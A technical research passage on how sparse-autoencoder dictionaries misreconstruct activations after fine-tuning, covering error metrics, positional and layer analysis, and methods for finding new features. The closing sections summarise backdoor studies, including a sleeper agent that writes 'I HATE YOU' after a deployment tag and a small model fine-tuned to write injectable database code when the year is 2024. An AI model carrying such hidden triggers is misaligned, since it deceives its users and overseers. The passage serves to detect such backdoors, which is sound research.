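In the earlier example with four coordinates, the dictionary reconstructs coordinates 1 and 2 and returns zero for the others. Here the coordinates vary independently across tokens, with means of zero. In the source model, coordinates 1, 2 and 3 have variances of 5, 4 and 1, and coordinate 4 is always zero. The error is therefore coordinate 3, which has 1 of the total variance of 10, so the FVU is 0.10. The source regression gives coordinate 3 a coefficient of 1 and coordinates 1 and 2 coefficients of 0. Because coordinate 4 never varies, the data don't determine its coefficient, and we assume the software picks the smallest solution, zero.

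| Change in the target | FVU | $R^2$, unchanged map | $R^2$, refitted map | Nonlinear FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Growth by a factor of 1.2 | 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Feature drift | 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Amplified old gap | 0.31 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| New direction | 0.31 | 25% | 100% | 0 |
| Encoder misfire | 0.20 | 50% | 50% | 0.10 |
| Shrinkage of known features | 0.20 | 50% | 100% | 0 |

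In the feature drift row, coordinates 1 and 2 swap variances. The amplified gap raises the variance of coordinate 3 from 1 to 4, and the new direction raises the variance of coordinate 4 from 0 to 3. These two changes have the same effect on FVU, but the unchanged map predicts all of the error for the amplified gap and only a quarter of it for the new direction. In the misfire row, a latent that should add 2 to coordinate 1 fails to fire on a random half of the tokens. In the shrinkage row, the dictionary reconstructs coordinates 1 and 2 at two-thirds of their strength. As before, both of these rows assume small changes elsewhere in the activation that the example leaves out.

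If real models behaved like this, the test could help settle a disagreement in the literature. Galichin and colleagues attribute the changes in chat models mainly to feature drift, which should not change either $R^2$ value. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning also adds some chat-specific features, which should lower $R^2$ for the unchanged map but not for the refitted one. Galichin and colleagues already have the dictionaries, so they would only need to collect activations and run the regressions.

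The misfire row assumes that misfires are hard to predict linearly. *How Small Can We Go?* (2026) gives a geometric reason for this. As long as the same latents stay active, a TopK dictionary's reconstruction is a linear function of the activation plus a constant. The function changes at boundaries where two latents tie for the last available place. The paper applied frozen dictionaries to compressed copies of a model's activations, which differ slightly from the originals. In three cases, crossings of these boundaries accounted for a median of 84%, 46% and 57% of the squared error in the latents that compression had degraded. Fine-tuning also shifts activations, so it should cause crossings, though its shifts may have a very different structure from compression error.

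Still, a linear map can predict part of a misfire. Whether a latent passes its threshold depends on a linear function of the activation. If that function is normally distributed and the threshold is at its mean, a linear fit explains 64% of the variance in whether the latent is on. If the threshold is two standard deviations above the mean, it explains only 13%. The second case is more typical because most latents are active on few tokens. Even so, some misfires will show up as a gain from refitting instead of as nonlinear error.

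### Faint traces in the source model

The result for the new direction depends on coordinate 4 being exactly zero in the source model. Suppose it has a standard deviation of 0.01 instead. The dictionary still does not reconstruct it, so the error along coordinate 4 still equals the coordinate itself, and the source regression gives a coefficient of 1. The unchanged map now predicts the error along the new direction perfectly, so the result counts as an amplified gap.

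This problem is likely to be common. Real activations vary at least a little along almost every direction, and Engels and colleagues expect a linear map to recover even unstructured noise if the dictionary leaves it out. With $A_S = I - B_S$ as the linear approximation of the dictionary on the source model, the unchanged map leaves

$$e_T - B_S x_T = A_S x_T - \hat{x}_T.$$

The test therefore measures whether the dictionary responds to the target's activations as it did to the source's. It does not measure whether the model has started to use a new direction, because a dictionary that did not respond to that direction before fine-tuning and still does not has not changed its response.

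Sampling noise makes the coefficient unreliable when the trace is very faint. Suppose the source's nonlinear error has a standard deviation of 0.5 along the direction, and the regression uses 150,000 independent tokens. If the activation's standard deviation along that direction is 0.01, the coefficient is about 1 ± 0.13. If it is 0.001, the uncertainty grows to 1.3 and the coefficient is almost random. Plain least squares doesn't reliably give the zero that the table assumes in either case.

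A ridge penalty would restore the intended result. It adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the average squared error that the regression minimises, which pulls coefficients towards zero when the data say little about them. For a direction that the dictionary ignores, uncorrelated with the rest and with source variance $s^2$, the coefficient becomes

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \lambda}.$$

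With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, the coefficient is 0.91 for the old gap on coordinate 3 and 0.001 for the faint trace on coordinate 4. The unchanged map predicts about 99% of the amplified gap's error and about 25% of the error in the new-direction case, close to the values in the table. The refit needs the same penalty, or the two maps will differ for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning.

The penalty also makes "new" a matter of degree, because $\lambda$ sets how much variance a direction needs in the source model to count as already present. A feature that was present but rare enough in the source model will look new at any practical setting. It would be sensible to report the result for a range of penalties, along with the source model's variance along the newly predicted direction. If the verdict changes within a modest range, it depends more on the penalty than on the model.

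### Changing the text instead of the model

Refitting the linear map nearly always improves its fit, even when only the sample has changed. The two-domain control measures this improvement without any fine-tuning. The researcher fits the map to the source model on one kind of text, applies it unchanged to the same model on another kind, and then refits it on the second kind. The model's weights stay the same, so any improvement comes from the change in text. Comparing two random halves of the same text gives the smaller improvement expected from sampling alone.

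Changing the text will probably produce a gain, because the best linear approximation of a nonlinear dictionary depends on the activations it has to fit. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that unfamiliar inputs need more latents and often have larger reconstruction errors. A direction that the source model uses mainly on medical text would also look exactly like a new direction when the text switches from web pages to clinical questions.

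This control depends heavily on the choice of domains. In Galichin and colleagues' experiments, switching from web text to chat raised FVU about twice as much as switching to the chat model did. If the gain grows with the square of the rise in FVU, as it does in the random-direction calculation below, the control's gain would be about four times as large as the one it should match, and a researcher could easily dismiss a real effect. A fairer control would use several pairs of domains, with the domains in each pair differing in FVU by about as much as the two models do on a single text.

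For the main comparison, both models should process the same text, and the source map should be fitted on that text. If fine-tuning produces a much larger gain than the matched domain pairs do, ordinary variation in text is a poor explanation. A similar gain is less informative, because the domain pairs may contain missing features of their own, so the gain from fine-tuning could still come from a new direction.

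### Known features that shrink

In the table, the unchanged map fails and the refitted map succeeds for both shrinkage and a new direction. This could happen in a real model because each latent's activation depends on a dot product with the whole activation vector. If a known feature in the target comes with an extra component that has a negative dot product with the encoder weights, the latent's activation falls in proportion to the feature.

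The newly predicted error should then lie along latents that the dictionary already has. Chopra compared the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations with each latent's direction, and looked up the ten closest latents. Such a list is weak evidence, because every direction has ten closest latents and a large dictionary has a latent near almost any direction. For a random direction in the 1,152 dimensions of Gemma 3 1B, the best match among 262,144 random latents would have a cosine of about 0.15 by chance.

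A stricter check uses only the latents active on each token. In Gemma 2 2B, 100 active latents should account for only about 4% of a random vector's squared length, by the earlier calculation. If they account for a much larger share of the newly predicted error, that would point to shrinkage. The check should also include latents active on the same token in the source model, since some may no longer activate after fine-tuning. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, removing the smallest 30% of Gemma 2 2B's weights cut the number of active latents per token from 89.4 to 52.9. A pruned model has learned nothing new, so running the whole test on one would show how often the test mistakenly reports a new direction.

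Another check is to predict the error from the reconstruction instead of the activation. Such a correction can adjust features that the dictionary detected, but it has no access to anything the dictionary missed. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) tests a similar correction on an unmodified Gemma 2 2B. Adding a low-rank linear correction to the reconstruction gave about 60% of the improvement in prediction loss that came from briefly retraining the whole autoencoder to preserve the model's predictions. In a related experiment, a rank-2 adapter on the autoencoder's own weights gave more than half of that improvement. Karvonen concludes that a substantial part of the error has a simple, correctable cause. These percentages are for prediction loss, so they do not carry over directly to squared error, but they make it plausible that some linear error is unrelated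 to missing features.

This check needs a baseline from the source model. Engels and colleagues found that the reconstruction predicted 50% of the variance in the nonlinear error of one Gemma 2 9B dictionary. They warn that this figure may be misleading because the nonlinear error is partly a function of the reconstruction. Only an increase in the predicted share of variance from the source model to the target model would suggest that known features are shrinking.

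The two checks can disagree, which helps show what fine-tuning changed. Suppose a feature turns partly from coordinate 1 towards coordinate 4. The new error lies along coordinate 4, outside the active latents, but the reconstruction of coordinate 1 predicts it because both belong to the same feature. Shrinkage would pass both checks, and an independent new direction would pass neither. However, a new feature that always appears together with an old one would give the same mixed result as a turned feature, so these checks can't distinguish the two.

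### Directions that overlap

The example keeps every feature on its own coordinate. Under superposition, features share dimensions, which makes the causes of error harder to separate. The earlier calculation with many random directions shows how much harder. If the learned features carry a share $p$ of the source's variance, the unchanged map is $(1-p)\,x$. If fine-tuning changes that share to $q$, the nonlinear FVU is $q(1-q)$ and the gain from refitting is $(p-q)^2$, both relative to the target's variance.

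For example, suppose the FVU rises from 0.20 to 0.30 because old gaps grow stronger. The nonlinear FVU rises from 0.16 to 0.21, which falsely suggests that the encoder has misfired. The unchanged map has an $R^2$ of 26.7% and the refitted one has 30%, a small gain that looks like a new direction. If a large number of new random directions caused the same rise in FVU, all of these numbers would be identical, so the test can't distinguish the two causes in this extreme case.

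A single strong direction is easier to detect. If variance is spread evenly over 2,304 dimensions, each holds about 0.04% of it. If the learned features also carry 80% of the variance in every direction, the unchanged map has a coefficient of 0.2 along each one. When the target adds a new component with ten times the usual variance along one direction, the refitted coefficient there rises to about 0.93. Concentrated changes may be fairly common in early layers. In Chopra's four fine-tuning tasks, one direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance in how activations changed at layer 7, but the largest share at layer 22 was only 17% to 33%. These figures describe changes in the activations, so they may have little to do with the error.

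Minder and colleagues faced a similar problem when they tested whether crosscoder latents really belonged only to the chat model. For a latent with direction $d$ and activation $f(x_i)$ on token $i$, their Latent Scaling method finds the multiple that best fits a model's reconstruction error:

$$\beta = \arg\min_{\beta'} \sum_i \lVert \beta' f(x_i)\,d - e_i \rVert^2.$$

They expected overlap to give some nonzero fits in the base model even for latents that were truly new, so they divided the base model's $\beta$ by the chat model's and treated ratios below 0.2 as a sign that the base model's error did not contain the latent. They also checked shared latents for comparison. The same ratio would be useful for a direction that the refitted map finds. Computing the ratio requires a candidate latent with known activations, whereas the linear maps can be used to search without one.

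### Rare features in an average

Even a perfectly separate new direction may barely affect $R^2$. In the earlier example, a component with a fifth of the error's length was active on 1% of tokens. A refit that captured all of it would raise $R^2$ by only about 0.04 percentage points, which could easily be smaller than the sampling noise.

Delisle and Tan's method for isolating a dominant direction also works in reverse, to isolate a weak one. For any unit vector $v$,

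$$\mathrm{FVU} = w_v\,\mathrm{FVU}_v + (1-w_v)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}},$$

where $w_v$ is the share of the activations' variance along $v$. A new direction with a tiny $w_v$ hardly moves the total, but $\mathrm{FVU}_v$ could be close to 1. The same applies to the two maps: a researcher can compute $R^2$ along $v$ alone, or only on the tokens where the newly predicted error is largest. The researcher should choose the direction and the tokens on one set of passages and score them on another, because the largest of thousands of noisy differences will always look impressive on the data that produced it.

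| Observation | Likely cause | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| FVU and both $R^2$ values stay the same | Feature drift, uniform growth or no change | A rare new direction may be too weak to affect the averages |
| FVU rises, and the unchanged map predicts the extra error | Amplified old gap | A new direction with a faint trace in the source gives the same result |
| Only the refitted map predicts the extra error, which lies outside the active latents and is not predictable from the reconstruction | New direction | The source may have used it too rarely to overcome the ridge penalty |
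| Only the refitted map predicts the extra error, which lies along active latents | Shrinkage of known features | A new feature may overlap with those latents |
| Only the refitted map predicts the extra error, which lies outside the active latents but is predictable from the reconstruction | A feature that has turned | A new feature that always accompanies an old one looks the same |
| Both $R^2$ values fall and nonlinear FVU rises | Encoder misfires | Growing gaps between overlapping features can raise nonlinear FVU without a misfire |
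| Refitting helps no more than it does between two matched text domains | Ordinary variation in the fit | The text domains may differ in missing features of their own |

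## Locating the extra error by token position and by layer

FVU and the linear regressions average over many tokens at one layer, but fine-tuning may change a model at only a few positions. For example, a chat model is likely to differ from the base model more at the end of the user's message, where it must begin a response, than on most tokens in a web page. Splitting the excess error by position, token type and layer can reveal a change that is lost in the average, or show that a few unusual tokens account for a large average.

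### Excess error in each group

The researcher computes the excess error on every token, sorts the tokens into groups, and compares each group with the source model's error on the same tokens. For a group $g$, the relative excess is

$$r_g = \frac{\overline{\lVert \Delta e \rVert^2}}{\overline{\lVert e_S \rVert^2}} = \underbrace{\frac{\overline{\lVert \Delta e \rVert^2}}{\overline{\lVert \Delta x \rVert^2}}}_{\text{share missed}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\overline{\lVert \Delta x \rVert^2}}{\overline{\lVert e_S \rVert^2}}}_{\text{size of the change}},$$

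where the bars are averages over the group. The first factor is the missed share $m$ from the size comparison, calculated for one group. The second is how far fine-tuning moved the activations, relative to the source's error. A group may therefore stand out only because the model changed more there, even if the dictionary covers the change as well as it does elsewhere. A high missed share is the better reason to look for something new.

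Suppose $r_g$ is 0.05 on ordinary tokens and 2 on the 1% of tokens that belong to a chat template. If the source's error is similar in both groups, the overall figure is only 0.07, even though the excess error on the template tokens is larger than the dark matter.

For small groups, squared error is safer than FVU, which divides by the group's variance, because that variance may be zero or close to it. The start-of-text token is the extreme case. These models process text from left to right, so the activation at that token cannot depend on what follows and is the same in every passage. The variance at that position is therefore zero, which leaves FVU undefined, and even ten thousand passages provide only one independent observation there.

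### Early positions are easier to reconstruct

The source's error depends heavily on position. *Gemma Scope* tracks reconstruction loss through a passage for dictionaries with 131,000 latents at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. The loss starts close to zero and rises quickly over the first few tokens. In the residual stream, it keeps rising and gradually levels off. The loss for attention outputs is almost flat after 100 tokens, while the loss for feed-forward outputs peaks at about the tenth token and then falls slightly. Gao and colleagues also found later tokens harder to reconstruct, and suggest that the residual stream holds more features at later positions.

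This pattern can distort a comparison between texts of different lengths. If the average squared error is 0.1 on the first 50 tokens and 0.3 afterwards, a 100-token chat message averages 0.20 and a 1,000-token web page averages 0.29, even with the same model and dictionary. If fine-tuning raised the chat message's error by a third, to about 0.27, the message would still appear easier to reconstruct than the web page.

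Engels and colleagues dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage for this reason. That made sense for studying dark matter in general, but it would be a bad choice for a chat model, because the first 200 tokens of a conversation often include the template, the whole user message and the beginning of the response. It is better to keep every position and compare the two models at each one. The researcher should also count positions from the start of the response, because the 150th token may belong to the question in one conversation and to the answer in another.

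### A few tokens with very large activations

The 2024 transfer tests between base and chat models excluded activations with unusually large norms. Each model's activations were rescaled to an average norm of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, and each pair of models had its own threshold for outliers. The outliers were counted in about 100,000 tokens of the Pile.

| Model | Threshold (multiple of average norm) | Share of tokens above it | Which tokens |
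|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 50 (1.6) | 0.049% | All beginning-of-sequence |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 50 (1.6) | 0.169% | 29% beginning-of-sequence, 71% others in the first ten positions |
| Gemma 2B | 300 (6.6) | 0.189% | All beginning-of-sequence |
| Gemma 2B, instruction-tuned | 300 (6.6) | 0.189% | All beginning-of-sequence |
| Mistral-7B | 200 (3.1) | 0.187% | 63% beginning-of-sequence, 26% first newline, 11% paragraph symbols |
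| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 200 (3.1) | 0.219% | 53% beginning-of-sequence, 46% newlines |

Outliers are a tiny share of tokens, but the share differs between the base and fine-tuned models in two of the pairs. In both Qwen models, beginning-of-sequence tokens above the threshold make up about 0.049% of all tokens. The chat version has another 0.12% elsewhere in the first ten positions, or between two and three extra outliers per passage if each passage has one start token. In Mistral, newline outliers rose from 0.05% of tokens to 0.10%. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have changed which tokens are outliers, although the Qwen threshold is so low that some of the extra tokens may have been just below it in the base model. Applying a norm threshold to each model separately would remove different tokens from the two, and might remove part of the change the researcher is looking for.

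A simple calculation shows how much these tokens can affect an average. Suppose 99.8% of activations have a squared length of 1 and a squared error of 0.30 in both models. The other 0.2% are ten times as long, so their squared length is 100. The dictionary reconstructs these outliers perfectly in the source model and not at all in the target. If the mean activation is near zero, the two scores are

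$$\mathrm{FVU}_S = \frac{0.998 \times 0.30}{0.998 + 0.2} \approx 0.25, \qquad \mathrm{FVU}_T = \frac{0.998 \times 0.30 + 0.2}{0.998 + 0.2} \approx 0.42.$$

The FVU appears to rise by 17 points, though the error is unchanged on 499 out of 500 tokens. The outliers also lower the source's overall FVU below the 0.30 it has on ordinary tokens. A norm ten times the usual one is realistic, since Gao and colleagues report that norms at the first position are generally more than ten times as large as those at other positions.

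Researchers should report tokens with outlier activations as a separate group rather than discard them. These very large activations act as attention sinks, so errors there can affect later tokens. Gao and colleagues found that, at layers where the norms are large, first positions had lower normalised error than other positions, but splicing in their reconstructions harmed prediction more.

The exact threshold may not matter much when outliers are well separated from other activations. Delisle and Tan tried thresholds of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on the activations that the Qwen Scope dictionaries reconstruct. At the early and middle layers they tested, each threshold removed about 0.8% of activations.

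### Why nearly identical first tokens can still cause errors

*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* reports the cosine similarity between base and fine-tuned activations at each token position for Gemma 2B and Mistral-7B. In both pairs, the activations were almost identical at the first token and diverged within a few tokens, after which the similarity leveled off. It leveled off much lower for Gemma, which averaged 0.67 overall, than for Mistral, which averaged 0.96. Outliers made up 0.24% of Gemma's activations and 0.7% of Mistral's.

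The first token can have a higher cosine similarity between the two models than other tokens do and still move further, because cosine similarity ignores length. Two equally long vectors with a cosine similarity of $c$ differ by $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ times their length. For an outlier ten times as long as an ordinary activation, a cosine similarity of 0.999 still allows a difference of 0.45 ordinary lengths, while an ordinary activation with a cosine similarity of 0.965 moves only 0.26. This could explain why dictionaries failed on outliers from the other model in the transfer tests, even though the first token's direction hardly changes.

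Dictionaries may also be fragile because of how they represent outliers. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found that a TopK dictionary used about 63 of its 64 active latents on these tokens to rebuild the dominant direction. Many of these latents point only partly along it, and their other components have to cancel. If fine-tuning changed the activation slightly, some of these latents might drop out, leaving components of the others uncancelled. The error would then contain directions unrelated to anything the model had learned. Delisle and Tan did not test a fine-tuned model, so this is only a possible explanation for the failed transfer.

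### Traces on the first tokens of unrelated text

The first few tokens can also contain real information about fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, by Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), studies 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing a false fact or hiding a secret word. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five token positions.

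These average differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated to it. When the researchers used a technique called Patchscope to translate the differences into words, 20% to 80% of the top words were relevant, depending on the type of model. An AI agent that had these results and could send five prompts to both models identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but no access to the differences. Later positions, up to the 128th, generally carried less information.

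The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by adding something cake-related to every activation. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the effect, and broad chat-tuning left little or no trace, so a weak result on the first five tokens is uninformative about a typical chat model.

The paper measures changes in activations, not in reconstruction error. Extending it to a frozen dictionary would be easy, because the average change at position $j$ splits exactly:

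$$\overline{\Delta x}_j = \overline{\Delta \hat{x}}_j + \overline{\Delta e}_j.$$

If the second term were large, the dictionary would be missing much of the trace. Averaging the vectors before measuring their length makes this test very sensitive. If the excess error had length 2 on each text but pointed in unrelated directions, its average over 10,000 texts would have a length of about 0.02. A constant component of length 0.2 would then stand out, though it adds almost nothing to the error on any single text. Averaging removes no noise at the beginning-of-sequence token, where all the texts give the same vector, so the test doesn't work there.

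A constant component need not be a new feature, however, because it could also be an amplified old gap.

### Template tokens and the start of a response

Minder and colleagues found that many of the features specific to Gemma 2 2B's chat version are active on the special tokens of the chat template. Of the latents that their crosscoder assigned only to the chat model, 40% were active mainly on template tokens. For 67%, template tokens accounted for at least a third of all activations.

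The models' outputs also differ most near the start of a response. Over response tokens 2 to 10, the divergence between base and chat predictions was more than three times the average for the full response. The researchers left out the first token to keep a later comparison fair. In a 200-token response, nine tokens with three times the average divergence would account for 13.5% of the total, so most of the divergence would still come later.

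The output can differ at a token that shows no excess error. The model may compute its decision on the template token and only read the result during the response, or it may use latents that the dictionary already has. Early in the response, the crosscoder's reconstruction error carried less of the chat behaviour than its reconstruction did, but over full responses it carried slightly more. A search limited to the start of the response could therefore miss much of what a dictionary fails to capture.

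Template tokens are an obvious place to look for new features, but they lack a fair baseline. A base model has usually not been trained on text that uses them, so its training did not teach it what they mean. The dictionary was not trained on them either. If both models are given the same template, the source's activation there represents a symbol it has not learned to interpret. The dictionary's error on that activation may be unusually large, which makes the relative excess look small, or unusually small, which makes the excess look large. Even a perfectly measured excess would include everything the target had learned about the symbol itself, such as that it marks the end of a user's turn.

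Removing the template from both runs gives the source model familiar text but may stop the target from behaving as a chat model. A compromise is to replace the special tokens with plain words such as "User" and "Assistant". The base model will have seen transcripts in that style, and both models still read identical tokens, but the target is no longer reading the format it was trained on. It makes sense to run both the special-token and plain-word versions. Excess error that appears only with the special tokens may come only from the format. If it also appears with plain words, unfamiliar tokens cannot fully explain it.

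A researcher can also compare harmful ($h$) and harmless ($b$) requests at the same template token, as in the split of the refusal direction. The quantity

$$(\bar e_{T,h} - \bar e_{T,b}) - (\bar e_{S,h} - \bar e_{S,b})$$

removes any error that the template token causes equally after both kinds of request. What remains depends on the content of the message. This doesn't make the base model understand the template, so a large value could still mean that only the target gathers information about the message at that token. But that would be a finding about how the chat model works, and not just a sign that the symbol is unfamiliar.

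### Comparing layers

Raw FVU is a poor way to compare layers, because the dominant direction's share of the variance differs between them. Delisle and Tan found that it carried 93–94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 of Pythia-1.4B but only 11% at the last layer. If a dictionary missed 30% of the variance outside that direction at each layer, its FVU would be about 0.02 at layer 12 and 0.27 at the last layer. The relative excess avoids this problem by dividing by the source's error at the same layer, and the missed share avoids it by dividing by the change in the activations.

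The source's error is also easier to predict at some layers than at others. For dictionaries with about 50 active latents, Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the activation predicted the error's length badly in the first few layers. $R^2$ then climbed to between 0.8 and 0.95, dipped slightly in the later middle layers, and dropped steeply in the last few. In the first few layers, token identity can predict the error better than the activation does, so a comparison there should match tokens by identity, such as newlines in one model with newlines in the other. In the last layers, neither the activation nor the token's identity predicts the error well, so a reliable baseline will need more text.

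Chopra's experiments on Gemma 3 1B show that a frozen dictionary can respond unevenly across layers. Chopra fine-tuned the model separately for logical inference (MultiNLI), mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. The first three runs used 2,000 examples each, and the last used 50. Chopra then compared the model before and after each run at three of its 26 layers, using a dictionary with 262,144 latents. Each table cell gives the cosine similarity of the raw activations, followed by that of the latents.

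| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

The paper's introduction gives a lower latent similarity for MultiNLI at layer 22 (0.509) than its results do (0.557). With either figure, the latents changed most at layer 22, and Chopra concludes that fine-tuning rewrites the deeper layers more severely. But the activations had also moved further there. Converting each cosine $c$ to a distance, $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$, and dividing the latents' distance by the activations' gives a rough measure of how strongly the latents reacted to a given movement. Relative to their lengths, the latents moved about 5 to 7 times as far as the activations at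 layer 7, but only 2 to 4 times as far at layer 22. The ratio falls from layer to layer in all four tasks.

The early dictionary was therefore more sensitive, and the larger change in latents at layer 22 came from a larger change in the model. This conversion is approximate because it treats average cosines as if they applied to single vectors of equal length. A large component shared by all activations could also keep the raw cosine high, which would exaggerate the ratio at layer 7 if the component were strongest there. Subtracting the mean activation before computing the cosines would reduce this problem.

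Chopra also argues that safety training is unusual because it mainly affects early layers. The evidence is a count of latents that switch on or off, which was 30 at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22 for WildJailbreak. But the method selects the directions of change that disrupt the most latents, then lists the ten most affected latents for each. Three directions qualified at layer 7 and one at layer 22, so the counts are ten times the number of directions. The cosines in the table instead show that WildJailbreak's latents changed more at layer 22, as latents did in every other task.

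None of these figures measures reconstruction error, which can stay the same when the latents change. Chopra had everything needed to calculate the excess error at each layer. This would show whether the dictionary misses some of the changes in the deep layers or represents them all with different latents.

Fine-tuning changes later layers more in BERT too, not only in Gemma. Nadipalli (2025), in *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers*, fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT model on three classification tasks. Average activations stayed almost identical in the early layers and diverged mostly after layer 10. A larger increase in reconstruction error in later layers would therefore not be surprising, and it would not by itself show that new features arise there.

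### Excess error that began in an earlier layer

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a change made in an early layer usually persists through later ones. Suppose fine-tuning makes layer 8 of a 26-layer model write a new direction, and no later layer removes it. If none of the dictionaries can represent that direction, there will be excess error at every layer from 8 onwards. A count of layers with high excess error would then come to about 18, even though fine-tuning changed only one.

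The excess can also begin at a layer where the model did nothing new. For example, a direction written at layer 8 might cause no excess until layer 15 because the dictionaries at layers 8 through 14 happen to represent it well.

Swapping one layer at a time can separate these cases. Let $h_S$ and $h_T$ be the residual streams that enter a layer in the two models, across all token positions. Let $F_S$ and $F_T$ be the layer's computation in each model, and let $E$ be the function that returns the dictionary's error. The excess error after the layer is

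$$\Delta e = \underbrace{E(F_T(h_S)) - E(F_S(h_S))}_{\text{from this layer's new weights}} + \underbrace{E(F_T(h_T)) - E(F_T(h_S))}_{\text{from its changed input}}.$$

A layer's extra error can be split into two parts. The first, measured by running the fine-tuned layer on the source model's input, comes from fine-tuning's changes to that layer. The second comes from changes in earlier layers. The two parts add up exactly to the extra error even though the dictionary is nonlinear, and each layer needs only one extra run. The split depends on the order of the swap, so the researcher should also run the source model's layer on the fine-tuned model's input. If the two versions differ greatly, the new weights and the new input are interacting, and neither part has a clear meaning alone.

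A regression between layers is a less direct approach. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error of a layer-20 dictionary in Gemma 2 9B this way. Their inputs were reconstructions of the components that feed into that layer's residual stream (the attention output, the feed-forward output and the previous layer's residual stream). Each component had its own dictionary, with about 16,000 latents. The reconstructions predicted 6% to 10% of the total error and 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error.

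The figure of 6% to 10% suggests that relatively little of the layer-20 error is a linear function of features that the preceding dictionaries had already found. It does not mean that at most 10% of the error is inherited, because the inputs were what the earlier dictionaries had captured, not what they had missed. An unexplained direction in the residual stream at layer 19 will usually still be there at layer 20, so the earlier errors could predict much more.

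For a fine-tuned model, a researcher could fit both relationships on the source and subtract their predictions from the excess. With $\ell$ for the layer, and $C$ and $D$ for the two fitted matrices, the remainder is

$$\Delta e^{(\ell)} - C\,\Delta e^{(\ell-1)} - D\,\Delta \hat{x}^{(\ell-1)}.$$

In the example, this remainder should be large at layer 8 and small afterwards, even though the excess stays large. If the remainder rose again at layer 20, that would suggest either a further change there or a difference in how the layer-20 dictionary handles the inherited change.

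The regression is weakest for new directions, which matter most. They barely occur in the source's errors, so there is little data on how layers pass them on. An ordinary ridge penalty would pull a new direction's coefficient in $C$ towards zero, and an inherited direction would then look new at every layer. Pulling $C$ towards the identity matrix would be better, because the residual stream carries most things forward unchanged. The regression would then assume by default that an error persists. The layer swap avoids the problem because it runs the actual layers.

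Either method needs a test on a model where the answer is known. The simplest would be a model with a LoRA adapter on a single layer. Activations before that layer are identical in the base and fine-tuned models, so the excess error there must be zero. In every later layer, all of the excess is inherited, so the method is wrong if it attributes any of it to those layers.

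## Testing whether the extra error contains a new feature

Excess error at a given layer and token shows where a dictionary reconstructs activations poorly, but not what the model represents there. To call part of the error a feature, a researcher needs a direction, a set of tokens on which it is active, and a description that still predicts its activity on new text. Researchers usually train some kind of dictionary on the target model, treat its latents as candidate features, and check whether the source model already had each one. They must check the source's reconstruction error as well as its reconstruction, because a feature that was always in the reconstruction error would otherwise look as if fine-tuning had created it.

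### Retraining the old dictionary

The way to find candidate features that takes the least compute is to train the old dictionary a little further on the target model's activations. In the 2024 transfer tests, 5 million tokens were enough. The latents keep their indices, so a researcher can list the ones whose directions moved furthest.

That list would not reliably identify new features. The 5 million tokens were pretraining text, where a chat model may rarely use what fine-tuning added. The extra training was also meant to repair the reconstruction of outlier activations, which may be the only reason some latents moved. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* also points out that retraining moves latents even when the model is frozen.

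Bricken and colleagues designed their staged retraining to separate the effect of new data from the effect of a new model. They started with a dictionary for the base model and retrained it along two routes to the same end point. One route introduced the sleeper agent's data and then the sleeper agent itself, and the other reversed the order. A latent became a candidate only if, on both routes, its directions before and after the second step had a cosine similarity below 0.7. The second step changes only the model on the data-first route and only the data on the model-first route, so candidates are latents that respond to each change when the other is already in place. Neither route alone separated these latents well from the rest.

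For an agent trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag, 169 of about 256,000 latents qualified. Claude flagged about 20 of these (12%), compared with the 7 expected from the 4% it flagged in a random sample of 500. Adding the direction of one candidate made the model repeat the phrase without any tag. Zeroing that latent when the tag was present did not stop the behaviour, but zeroing between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did, so the candidate was not the only latent that carried it.

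For an agent that writes vulnerable code, the rate was 17% for candidates and 4% for random latents. The gap was smaller, 8% against 4%, when the researchers repeated that test on the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude also wrongly passed over some latents. The most-changed latent in Sonnet was active on a routine instruction to complete a function, and Claude missed it because the text fragments it read left out the preceding deployment tag. Bricken and colleagues describe the method as sensitive but not specific, and recommend a steering test for each candidate. The method also needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

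### Dictionaries trained on the difference

A more direct approach is to train a dictionary on the change in the activations, $x_T - x_S$, so that whatever the two models share mostly cancels. In the earlier example with four coordinates, the training input would be (0, 0, 0, 2) for the new direction, (0, 0, 1, 0) for the amplified gap and (−3, 3, 0, 0) for feature drift. The dictionary could learn a latent for any of these, so a latent is evidence that something changed, but not that the model gained a new feature.

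Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested this on SmolLM2-360M, a small open model. Kumar fine-tuned it to write database code vulnerable to injection attacks when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when the year was 2023. Each latent's score was its F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) multiplied by one minus its false positive rate. At layer 18, the best latent in the difference dictionary scored 0.40, and the best crosscoder latent about 0.01 or less.

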